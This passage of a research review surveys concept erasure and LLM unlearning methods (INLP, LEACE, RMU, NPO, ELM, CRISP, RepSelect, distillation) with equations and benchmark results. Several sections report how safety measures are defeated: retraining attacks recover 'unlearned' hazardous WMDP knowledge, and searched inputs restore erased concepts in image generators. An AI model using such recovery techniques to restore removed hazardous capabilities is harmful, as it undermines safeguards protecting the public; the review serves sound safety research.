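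Language models occasionally get stuck repeating the same text. The researchers found features whose activation rises sharply when this happens, and showed that adding them induces repetition and subtracting them reduces it. By these tests, they were as good a target for a penalty as the Chinese feature. But they were also active when the model repeated a question at a user's request or copied out the options of a multiple-choice problem, so penalizing them could have damaged both abilities.

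The team used the features to improve output training instead. In each group of answers during RL, they generated one with the repetition feature turned up, so that the reward could penalize a bad example. In all three models they tried, endless repetition fell much faster and to a lower level than under ordinary RL. This addresses GRPO's weakness on rare defects, since training no longer depends on a defect occurring by chance.

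The Chinese feature is also active in both wanted and unwanted text, but the trainer can exempt the Chinese examples from the penalty. The team had no similarly simple rule for repetition.

### A stronger output penalty

Output-side methods have improved since the original comparison. In *TLPO*, Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026) have the model write an answer, then find the first token in the wrong language and take the 16 most probable candidates at that position. They train the model to make candidates that lead to the wrong language less probable and the others more probable. This training targets positions where wrong tokens have a high probability, so it avoids the fading gradient of the token penalty.

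Across four models and four languages, the share of answers containing an unwanted language other than English fell from 3.3% to 0.8%. Average accuracy on other tasks fell only from 58.4% to 58.1%. Plain fine-tuning reduced unwanted switching almost as much but cut accuracy to 50.7%. Choo and colleagues also tried GRPO but dropped it because the answers kept getting shorter. They did not test the feature penalty, and their prompts and definition of an error differ from those of Deng and colleagues, so the rates can't be compared directly.

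In a side experiment, Choo and colleagues trained on eight candidate tokens at a time, three of them in the wrong language, and found that wrong-language tokens outside the eight also became less probable. They conjecture that the model has components specific to each language, and that pushing down a few tokens weakens the component behind them all. If so, a well-aimed output penalty also weakens the language feature, without anyone having to find it, though they did not look at activations to check.

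### When switching pays

The switches discussed so far have no benefit. Nothing in Deng and colleagues' fine-tuning data rewards a stray Chinese word in a Thai answer, so relocation should be least likely there. Reasoning models are a harder case because switching languages may improve their accuracy. *Think Natively* (2025) describes a model trained by RL to reason in the user's language. Without the language-consistency reward, its accuracy rose and it answered every question in English. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, stays consistent in English and Russian but rapidly becomes less consistent in other languages as problems get harder.

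DeepSeek's model still switched languages after training with the reward. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that the model may reason and respond in English when the question is in neither English nor Chinese. They suggest that the underlying model, which mainly uses those two languages, reasons better in them. The tendency may have survived on inputs that the training mostly left out, or the training may never have affected it on those inputs.

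Deng and colleagues tested the Qwen3 models with reasoning mode off and left combining their penalty with RL to future work, so their experiment can't show whether a feature penalty would still work when switching languages improves the model's score.

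## What does erasing a concept from the representations guarantee?

Deng and colleagues lowered the Chinese feature, but this didn't guarantee that the rest of the network could no longer detect the concept. Concept erasure aims to provide that guarantee by changing a network's activations so that no classifier of a specified kind can read the concept from them. The best-known method has been proven to do this only for linear classifiers, and the later layers of a network are not linear, so they might still recover the concept.

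This research grew out of work on fairness, where the concept is typically a person's gender or race and the aim is to keep it from influencing decisions such as hiring. The early results concern outdated models, namely word vectors, small recurrent networks and BERT, a language model from 2018, but the mathematics does not depend on the model.

### An adversary in the loss

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a small network to judge the sentiment of tweets while hiding the author's race, which their data inferred largely from dialect. An encoder $h$ turns a tweet $x$ into a vector. A classifier $c$ predicts the sentiment $y$ from that vector, and an adversary predicts the race $z$. The adversary minimizes its own loss, while the encoder and the sentiment classifier minimize

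$$L\big(c(h(x)),y\big)-L\big(\mathrm{adv}(h(x)),z\big).$$

Because of the minus sign, the encoder's loss is lower when the adversary fails. This is in effect an internal penalty whose probe continues to train as the network changes, much like the refitted probe that worked for Libon and colleagues.

After 50 passes through the data, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time, where chance is 50%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same tweets. It reached 56.0% accuracy, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. Without an adversary, the figure was 64.5%. The adversary's near-chance accuracy therefore suggested complete removal, although training had removed only a little over half of the readable signal.

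Stronger adversaries did not solve the problem. Using five brought the new classifier's accuracy down to 54.8%, but using ten stopped the network from learning sentiment at all, and tripling the weight of a single adversary raised it to 60.2%. A likely reason for the gap is that training only requires the encoder to defeat its current adversary, which it can do by changing how it represents race, while the new classifier is trained on a frozen encoder whose representations no longer change.

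### Word vectors that only looked neutral

A word embedding gives each word one fixed vector. An influential 2016 method reduced gender bias in embeddings by deleting each gender-neutral word's component along a gender direction, roughly "he" minus "she". Every such word then scored zero on that direction.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, took the 1,000 words with the strongest original gender bias, half biased toward male and half toward female, and clustered their debiased vectors into two groups without using labels. The groups matched the original bias with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words predicted the original bias of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy.

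The deletion achieved so little because biased words still had the same neighbours. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". In the earlier two-number model, the method set $a$ to zero and left $b$ unchanged, so nothing moved from $a$ to $b$.

### Removing one direction after another

If one direction is not enough, one can keep going. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier with weights $w$ to read the concept and then replaces every vector $x$ by

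$$x-\frac{w^{\top}x}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w .$$

That classifier now gives every input the same score. INLP trains another classifier on the result, deletes its direction too, and repeats until no linear classifier does better than guessing the most common label. After 35 rounds on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. Ravfogel and colleagues expected this because they had set out to block only linear classifiers.

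Running many rounds of INLP also does a lot of damage to the representations. But Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, 2022) found that deleting a single direction, the difference between the class averages, protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP.

### LEACE and its theorem

Let $X$ be the activation and $Z$ the concept's label. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved that if the mean of $X$ is the same in every class, no linear predictor $b+AX$ of $Z$ can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss. The converse also holds.

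One half of the proof takes a line. For a convex loss, Jensen's inequality makes the average loss within a class at least as large as the loss at the class's average prediction, and for a linear predictor that is the prediction at the class mean:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(b+AX,\,Z)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(b+A\,\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z],\,Z)\big].$$

If every class mean equals $\mathbb{E}[X]$, the right-hand side is the loss of a constant guess. Conversely, if the means differ, adding a small linear term along their difference to the best constant guess lowers the cross-entropy, so the constant guess is not optimal.

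LEACE makes the smallest change, in mean squared distance, that equalizes the means:

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}PW\,(x-\mathbb{E}[x]).$$

Here $W$ is the whitening matrix, which rescales the activations so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation. $P$ projects onto the whitened cross-covariance between the activations and the concept, and $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening. The formula subtracts the part of $x$ that varies with the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, this removes at most one direction. In BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase part of speech, which has 18 classes. INLP removed 360 and still left some of the information readable.

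The guarantee holds on average over the whole dataset, but not necessarily within each group in it. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and then predicted each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between how often the classifier correctly classified men and women in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they refitted the classifier to the erased representations, the gap rose to 0.158. Ravfogel and colleagues had described a probable cause, which is that gender can still be readable among the nurses' biographies even when it can't be read across all the biographies together.

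### Four points that LEACE leaves unchanged

Suppose the activations are four equally likely points, $(\pm1,\pm1)$, and the concept is present when the two signs agree. The points with the concept, $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, have mean $(0,0)$, and so do the points without it, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. The cross-covariance is therefore zero, which already meets LEACE's criterion. So $P=0$ and $r(x)=x$, meaning LEACE leaves every activation unchanged.

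Yet the product $x_1x_2$ is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent. On these four points $x_1x_2=|x_1+x_2|-1$, and two ReLU units are enough to compute the absolute value, so the next layer could recover the concept perfectly.

The example also shows why the theorem specifies convex losses. The rule "present if $x_1+x_2>1$" is linear and gets three of the four points right, more than a constant guess does. This is consistent with the theorem because the number of wrong answers is not a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly warns about AUROC, a measure of how often a score ranks an example with the concept above one without it. The guarantee applies to the losses used to train most probes, such as cross-entropy, but not to every score people later report.

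Belrose and colleagues suggested building erasure into training, but left open whether gradient descent would then produce a nonlinear code for the concept that erasure doesn't remove. Something close to this has since happened in Fel and colleagues' toy network, which learned a product code like the one in the four-point example.

### Is a readable concept a used one?

In these results, a concept counts as a problem whenever a classifier can detect it in the representations. But a network's representations may contain information that its later layers don't use. Ravichander and colleagues (2020) found in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that probes could detect grammatical properties about equally well whether or not the model's task required them.

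Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, directly tested whether BERT uses a property to predict words. They deleted the property from BERT's last layer with INLP and measured how well BERT still predicted words. Deleting coarse part of speech cut accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while deleting equally many random directions cut it only to 89.7%. A probe could detect where phrases begin with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for always guessing the most common answer, but deleting that information did not worsen BERT's predictions. Across the six properties they tested, a probe's accuracy did not predict how much deleting the property hurt BERT's predictions.

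Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argued in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that deleting a probe's direction can remove information other than the target concept. Suppose gender and profession each have their own coordinate, and gender's coordinate alone separates men from women perfectly. If profession also helps to separate the hardest cases, a probe trained to maximize its margin still gives profession some weight. Deleting the probe's direction then damages the profession coordinate and mixes gender into it.

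They tested this on classifiers that they had trained not to use the concept, so erasing it should have changed nothing. When the concept was correlated with the task, INLP eventually made a classifier that detects contradictions between sentences no better than guessing. A loss of performance after erasure is therefore weak evidence that the model used the concept. Stopping INLP early could make a classifier depend more on the concept. In one synthetic task, changing the concept after a partial erasure shifted the classifier's predicted probabilities by about 25 percentage points, more than before the erasure.

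LEACE does less damage than INLP but has the same problem with correlated concepts. If a feature that the task needs is correlated with gender, its average differs between men and women, and LEACE must change it until the averages match. How important a concept appears also depends on the method used to erase it. When Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase part of speech at every layer of LLaMA 7B, the model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. It rose to 3.24 with an older method that also prevents linear classifiers from detecting part of speech.

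A better test of use is to change the concept's value and see whether the behaviour changes with it. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, tested BERT's choice between singular and plural verbs this way. They used separate probes to score how completely each intervention worked, from 0 to 1. INLP, which deletes the concept, scored 0.33. AlterRep, which uses the same classifiers to push an activation to the opposite value, scored 1.00, and at most settings it made BERT choose the wrong verb almost every time. This is strong evidence that BERT's final layer uses the concept. The comparison is somewhat unfair to deletion, as Canby and colleagues acknowledge, because every English subject has grammatical number and the probes had not been trained on activations without it.

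Deng and colleagues' tests on the Chinese feature were of this kind. For a trainer who cares only about present behaviour, whether the network uses a concept matters more than whether the concept can be read from its representations. Kumar and colleagues therefore suggest constraining a classifier's predictions instead of its representations, which is in effect an argument for output penalties. But a concept that the network merely ignores has not been removed, because later training can still make use of it.

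### Erasing what a nonlinear classifier can read

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) describes nonlinear erasure as largely an open problem. Belrose and colleagues had conjectured that no practical method could prevent every nonlinear classifier from detecting a concept without damaging other information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the activations could hold the concept in encrypted form.

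Blocking nonlinear classifiers also removes more useful information. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) erased concepts gradually and tracked how useful the representation remained. The four points show how such a loss can arise. Neither coordinate reveals anything about the concept alone, but together they determine it, so an eraser that blocks every classifier can keep only one of the two bits.

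*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) gives conditions for complete erasure. An encoder $e$ produces the erased representation $Z=e(X)$, and a decoder tries to rebuild $X$ from $Z$ and the concept's value $C$. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a measure of statistical dependence between $Z$ and $C$. If the reconstruction is perfect and $Z$ is independent of $C$, no classifier of any kind can recover the concept from $Z$, and no other erased representation retains more information about $X$. The four points meet these conditions when $C=x_1x_2$, because the encoder can keep $Z=x_1$ and the decoder can rebuild the pair as $(Z,\,CZ)$.

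The proof assumes that the concept is independent of everything worth keeping, but gender and profession are not independent of each other. It also does not guarantee that training will reach the ideal conditions. The evidence that a trained eraser has worked therefore still comes from classifiers and statistical tests that fail to find the concept. In practice, the method does well. On the BERT biographies, it reduced gender accuracy to about 56%, roughly chance, while keeping profession accuracy at about 74%. Obliviator kept profession accuracy at 56% to 61% for the same level of erasure. With a small Llama model, Simai and colleagues kept profession accuracy at 81%, though a classifier could still identify gender 63% of the time.

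*MANCE* (2026) addresses the damage that erasure does to other information by restricting edits so that the edited activations resemble those the network naturally produces. It can be added to any of these erasers.

### Do image generators lose an erased concept?

Most erasers for image generators change the model's weights and are usually tested by checking whether a prompt for the concept still produces it. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes removal, where the model becomes unlikely to produce the concept under any prompt, from avoidance, where the prompt leads the model to produce something else. Avoidance is what this report calls relocation across inputs, since other inputs may still produce the concept.

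They applied seven methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model that turns random noise into an image over many small steps, and erased ten kinds of object and three art styles. Besides ordinary prompts, they ran an automated search for inputs that bring the concept back. In another test, the original model made the first 10 of 50 steps and the edited model finished the image. These are the percentages of images in which a classifier recognized the concept, with accuracy on unrelated concepts in the last column:

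| Method | Ordinary prompt | Searched input | Finishing an image | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE (edits the layers linking text to image) | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x (fine-tunes those layers) | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE (edits those layers repeatedly) | 4.0 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u (fine-tunes the image network) | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| STEREO (trains against searched inputs) | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
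| Task Vector (learns the concept, then reverses the change) | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent (lowers the concept's likelihood) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

On ordinary prompts, all seven methods look successful, producing the erased concept less than 5% of the time. On inputs found by search, the rates range from 0.6% to 71.2%. The three methods that resist the search best also damage unrelated concepts most. One test is not enough, since STEREO withstands the kind of search it trained against but still produces the concept in 21.2% of the images it finishes.

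Gradient ascent is closest to an output penalty because it works on the likelihood of images and never targets an internal direction. It is also the hardest method to reverse in these tests. Resistance to reversal here seems to depend less on whether a method acts inside the network than on whether it weakens the model's ability to draw the concept or only the link from certain words to it. Newer work still treats that link as a weakness. *VisualErase* (2026) describes many existing methods as redirecting particular prompts towards other concepts, and according to *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026), erasure based on such prompts often fails on related prompts with different wording.

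Further training can also bring a concept back. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) used a method called MACE to erase ten celebrities from a generator, then fine-tuned it. After 20 steps with 250 training images, the celebrities reappeared at a rate of 12%. In another case, it erased cars, and the fine-tuned generator produced a car when asked for a photo of an airplane. Lu and colleagues' tests measure recovery without retraining, so even gradient ascent's low rates don't show how quickly the model would relearn what it had lost.

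## Does unlearning work better on representations or on answers?

Neither has a clear advantage. Right after unlearning, the ranking of methods differs from study to study. When researchers retrain the models on part of the forgotten material, most of the rest usually comes back, whether the unlearning acted on representations or on answers. Approaches that control which directions or weights the training changes, or that start again from fresh weights, do better.

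Unlearning is meant to make a trained model forget a subject without retraining it from scratch. The trainer supplies a forget set of texts on that subject and a retain set of other texts, on which the model should stay the same. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced 4,157 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and many experiments use them to measure forgetting. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing scores about 25%.

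### Penalizing the answers

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards. It minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

which lowers the probability of the texts in the forget set $D_f$. This loss has no lower limit. If a token has probability $p$, the push on its score is $1-p$, which grows as the token becomes less probable. Gradient ascent therefore pushes hardest on text that the model has already stopped producing. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that a model's general ability soon collapsed under this training and that its answers turned to gibberish. Gradient difference, a common variant, limits the damage by adding the ordinary training loss on the retain set.

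Negative preference optimization (NPO) is DPO without the preferred answer. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The gradient of the NPO loss is the gradient used in gradient ascent multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where $r$ is the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This weight is 1 at the start of training, when $r=1$. With $\beta=1$, it falls to about 0.02 once the text is a hundred times less probable than at the start, so training on that text nearly stops. With $\beta=0.1$, the weight is still 0.77 at that point, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

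Zhang and colleagues tested negative preference optimization (NPO) on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors whose biographies a model first learns by fine-tuning. Earlier methods struggled to make the model forget 10% of the authors, while NPO gave reasonable results at 50%. But the weight that keeps NPO stable depends only on the probability the model assigns to the text, so training can stop while the model still represents everything it knew.

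Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), from Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, gives the model something to imitate. The original model reads each text in the forget set three times: once plainly, once after a prompt $c_-$ that describes the writer as an expert on the subject, and once after a prompt $c_+$ that describes a novice. The target for the next token is

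$$P_{\text{erased}}(x_t)\;\propto\;P(x_t)\left(\frac{P(x_t\mid c_+)}{P(x_t\mid c_-)}\right)^{\eta}.$$

Suppose the right word has probability 0.6 and a vague one 0.4. The expert prompt changes these to 0.8 and 0.2, and the novice prompt to 0.4 and 0.6. With $\eta=1$, multiplying each original probability by its novice-to-expert ratio gives $0.6\times0.5=0.3$ and $0.4\times3=1.2$, which normalize to target probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. ELM then fine-tunes the model towards these targets, and towards its original probabilities on the retain set. When Gandikota and colleagues used a random target instead, Zephyr-7B still answered 57.9% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, compared with 29.7% under full ELM.

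### Overwriting the representation

Li and colleagues proposed an internal method built on the same contrast between novice and expert. The version they call CUT subtracts the model's activation on an expert prompt from its activation on a novice prompt, then trains the model to move its activations on the forget set along this difference. This makes CUT close to an internal counterpart of ELM. On Zephyr-7B, it lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, while accuracy on MMLU, the general test, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But accuracy on introductory virology and computer security fell sharply.

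Most later studies test representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which replaces the novice with noise. Its loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h_\theta(t)-c\,u\rVert_2^2\;+\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h_\theta(t)-h_0(t)\rVert_2^2 .$$

Here $h_\theta(t)$ is the activation at token $t$ in a chosen layer, and $h_0(t)$ is its value in the original model. The first term pulls activations on the forget set towards a fixed random direction $u$, scaled by $c$. The second term keeps activations on the retain set $D_r$ close to their original values. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes sampling the entries of $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and scaling the result to unit length.

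RMU doesn't need to find the direction that represents the subject, because it overwrites the whole activation. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* that this makes the model less confident in every token, so it gives wrong or nonsensical answers. This drop in confidence fits a model whose access to its knowledge is blocked at least as well as one that has lost the knowledge. They also found that RMU works less well in middle and later layers.

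CRISP, from Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, is much closer to the feature penalty that Deng and colleagues used on Chinese. It picks the SAE features that are active on many more tokens in the forget set than in the retain set, and then keeps those whose total activity is also proportionally much higher there. Fine-tuning minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{t\in D_f}\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\big[a_i(t)+\lambda c_t\big],$$

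where $a_i(t)$ is the strength of a chosen feature $i$ at token $t$ and $c_t$ is the average strength of all features there. Two further terms keep activations close to the original on the retain set and on a few sentences that protect fluency. In an earlier approach, researchers clamped such features while the model was running. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) recounts that this first did worse than RMU, and proposes a version that keeps more of the safe knowledge. Clamping leaves the weights untouched, though, so anyone who has them can switch it off.

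The labels on SAE features need checking before anyone penalizes the features. In Gemma-2-2B, CRISP selected one feature labeled as being about flowers and another labeled as being about financial crises. Closer inspection showed that the first was also active on texts about viral replication, and the second on texts about poisoning and terrorism. Suppressing either feature could therefore affect its unlabeled subjects as well as its labeled one.

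### Which method scores better straight after training?

Two studies compare ELM with RMU on the same questions, and one of them also includes CRISP. Each cell below gives accuracy on the WMDP questions, where lower is better, then accuracy on MMLU, where higher is better.

| Study | Model and subject | Original | ELM | RMU | CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandikota and colleagues | Zephyr-7B, biology | 64.4 / 58.5 | 29.7 / 56.6 | 30.5 / 57.5 | |
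| | Llama3-8B, biology | 71.2 / 62.1 | 33.3 / 57.2 | 49.4 / 40.1 | |
| Ashuach and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, biology | 68.3 / 61.2 | 41.4 / 55.3 | 34.5 / 59.5 | 30.9 / 60.3 |
| | Gemma-2-2B, biology | 55.3 / 46.3 | 27.8 / 35.8 | 27.8 / 42.8 | 29.7 / 46.3 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B, cybersecurity | 41.0 / 61.2 | 30.8 / 58.6 | 33.7 / 61.2 | 29.4 / 58.9 |
| | Gemma-2-2B, cybersecurity | 33.9 / 46.3 | 28.9 / 38.7 | 28.7 / 44.8 | 27.3 / 46.3 |

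ELM did far better than RMU on Llama3-8B in the first study but clearly worse on Llama-3.1-8B biology in the second. The models are different versions of Llama, but tuning probably explains much of the reversal, since Ashuach and colleagues tried 200 settings for every method. Each team also found that its own method did best overall. These scores therefore give little reason to prefer unlearning on either representations or answers.

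CRISP's lead over RMU is more informative, because both methods act on activations. CRISP usually removed about as much of the target knowledge or more and did less damage to general ability, which suggests that suppressing a few chosen features is less harmful than overwriting everything. When given a sentence about viral replication to continue, the RMU model repeated "is" and "being", while the CRISP model wrote ordinary biology. Gandikota and colleagues traced a similar problem in RMU to activations that stayed abnormal in size through all the later layers, whereas under ELM they returned to normal in the middle of the network.

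### Do the forgotten facts come back?

Linear probes suggested that the knowledge was gone. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict the correct answers from the activations of their unlearned models. Accuracy was barely above chance, so they concluded that CUT does more than mask the information. Gandikota and colleagues found the same for ELM and RMU. But a probe detects what the network computes on a given prompt, and the weights may store facts that the network no longer retrieves.

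Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test of the weights themselves. They start from a strict definition. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If unlearning has truly removed this fact, the final weights should look no different from those of a model that had learned 1949 instead. Formally, the mutual information between the weights after unlearning, $U(\theta)$, and the answer $Y$ must be zero:

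$$I\big(U(\theta);Y\big)=0.$$

Nobody can compute how much information remains in a large model's weights after unlearning, so researchers estimate it. They take a set of facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and make the model unlearn them. They then retrain it on four fifths of the facts and test it on the rest. Because the facts are independent, the retraining can't teach the model the ones it is tested on. If accuracy on those rises, the weights must still have held them after the unlearning.

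To check the logic, the researchers invented random birthdays and trained a model on four fifths of them. The model had never seen any of these birthdays before training. Its accuracy on the remaining fifth was at most 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

They applied the test to gradient difference, RMU and a third method that trains the model on wrong answers. For facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in its original training, every method failed, with a recovery rate of at least 88%. The recovery rate is accuracy on the test facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. It doesn't subtract guessing, so if the original model scores 60%, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 42%. A rate of 88% would still mean an accuracy of about 53%, well above chance.

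When Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU on the dates of historical events until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, the forgotten dates still returned, so weak training does not explain the recovery. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) similarly finds, without retraining the models, that gradient ascent, NPO and RMU tended either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to destroy too much else.

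The result was different for birthdays, which the models had learned by fine-tuning shortly before unlearning. The recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but still high for RMU. This favours acting on answers, but the result is fragile, because retraining did recover the birthdays with an earlier version of the dataset that accidentally contained a few duplicate names. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds knowledge superficially, which makes it easier to remove. If they are right, success on TOFU is little evidence that a method can remove knowledge from the original training, because models also learn about TOFU's invented authors by fine-tuning.

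RMU lowered accuracy more than gradient difference did when the forget set was related to the test facts but didn't necessarily include them. Gradient difference did best when unlearning and testing used the same question format. Neither method removed the knowledge, but these results fit the earlier prediction that output penalties carry over less well to other inputs.

### Where does the change land in the network?

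Two studies from 2026 offer an explanation for the recovery that applies to both kinds of method. Activations vary much more along some directions than others. The directions with the most variance carry content that many texts share, and those with little variance carry details specific to a few.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, measured how far Llama-3.1-8B's activations moved along each direction during unlearning and how far they moved back during retraining. Unlearning mostly changed the high-variance directions, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. In a simplified model of training, they derive the share recovered along direction $k$ as

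$$1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T),$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the direction, $T$ is the number of retraining steps and $c$ is a constant. If $c\sigma_k^2T=3$, retraining reverses 95% of the change. Along a direction with a hundredth of that variance, it reverses only 3%.

Their remedy is to delete the high-variance directions from the activations before computing an internal loss, so that the loss mostly changes the others. They call this minor component unlearning (MCU). They combined it with MLP Breaking, a loss that makes the outputs of certain layers perpendicular to their original values on the forget set, and with CIR, an existing method that filters the weight updates in a similar way. The table shows accuracy after unlearning and then after retraining in Deeb and Roger's test:

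| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Historical dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

The best combination's accuracy stays close to chance after retraining, and MMLU accuracy hardly falls. CIR accounts for most of the improvement. Without it, adding MCU to RMU lowered accuracy on the cybersecurity questions after retraining only from 54.6% to 53.9%. To check that the choice of directions mattered, Xiao and colleagues deleted an equal number of random ones, and accuracy after retraining was 37.6% rather than 31.6%.

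In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) compared five standard unlearning methods at equal damage, stopping each one once the model's predictions on Wikipedia text had drifted a fixed small distance from the original. In Llama-3.1-8B, 33–41% of the weight change they analysed from the standard methods lay along the 50 directions with the most variance, whether the methods acted on answers or on representations. For retraining, the figure was 34%.

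Their own method, RepSelect, combines the two approaches. It starts from the gradient of an output loss, the same negated cross-entropy that gradient ascent uses. It then shrinks the gradient's component along each leading direction in proportion to that direction's strength, so the component along a direction ten times as strong as the weakest in the group shrinks to a tenth. Only about 6% of RepSelect's change fell along the top 50 directions. After retraining, the probability of the forgotten answers remained further below its original level than with any rival method, by a factor of 4 to 40. That factor can be large just because the rivals' drop is close to zero, and on the biology questions, the nearest rivals had achieved little unlearning within the damage limit even before retraining.

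The results on tendencies are more directly relevant to dispositions. Sondej and colleagues also trained models to stop giving advice that involves cruelty to animals and to stop flattering users. On animal cruelty, the standard methods matched RepSelect at first, but retraining fully undid the standard methods' effect. For behaviour that doesn't show by default, RepSelect first trains an add-on that brings the behaviour out, computes the update with the add-on in place, and later discards the add-on. Leaving out this step made the unlearning less robust, especially for tendencies.

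This evidence has a gap. Deeb and Roger warned that their test can miss knowledge if unlearning hides each fact separately, because retraining on some facts then won't uncover the others. Low-variance directions carry details specific to individual texts, so unlearning along them might hide facts in this way. The facts in the *RepSelect* retraining set also differ from those in its test. Comparing relearning speed with that of a model that had never learned the material would avoid this problem.

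### Can two models give the same answers and differ inside?

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) made that comparison with small models. They trained one on equal amounts of English and Korean text and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's token probabilities on both languages until their outputs almost matched. No output penalty could do better, because the model now responded to Korean almost like one that had never seen it.

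When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster. They had also trained a network with random starting weights to copy the same oracle, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The two copies gave nearly the same outputs, so the difference in speed must have come from their starting weights. They got the same result with a model that learned to add, subtract, multiply and divide, and then had to forget the last two.

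This is strong evidence that training on outputs can suppress an ability without removing it, but it doesn't show that internal methods work better. Lee and colleagues also tried RMU, gradient difference and a method that makes the model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible, and all three models relearned the ability quickly. Distillation, which trains a fresh network to copy an unlearned model's outputs, slowed relearning in every case, sometimes nearly to the pace of a model trained on filtered data. The fresh network learns only from outputs in which the ability barely appears, even if the old weights still hold it.

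The quality of those outputs affects how well the distilled network resists relearning. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the model with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division, while the uncertainty method left it with 80% and 1.3%. The network distilled from the RMU model was less resistant to relearning than the one distilled from the uncertainty method's model.

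Full distillation costs a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old weights without discarding them completely. Their method, UNDO, starts the new model from

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N,$$

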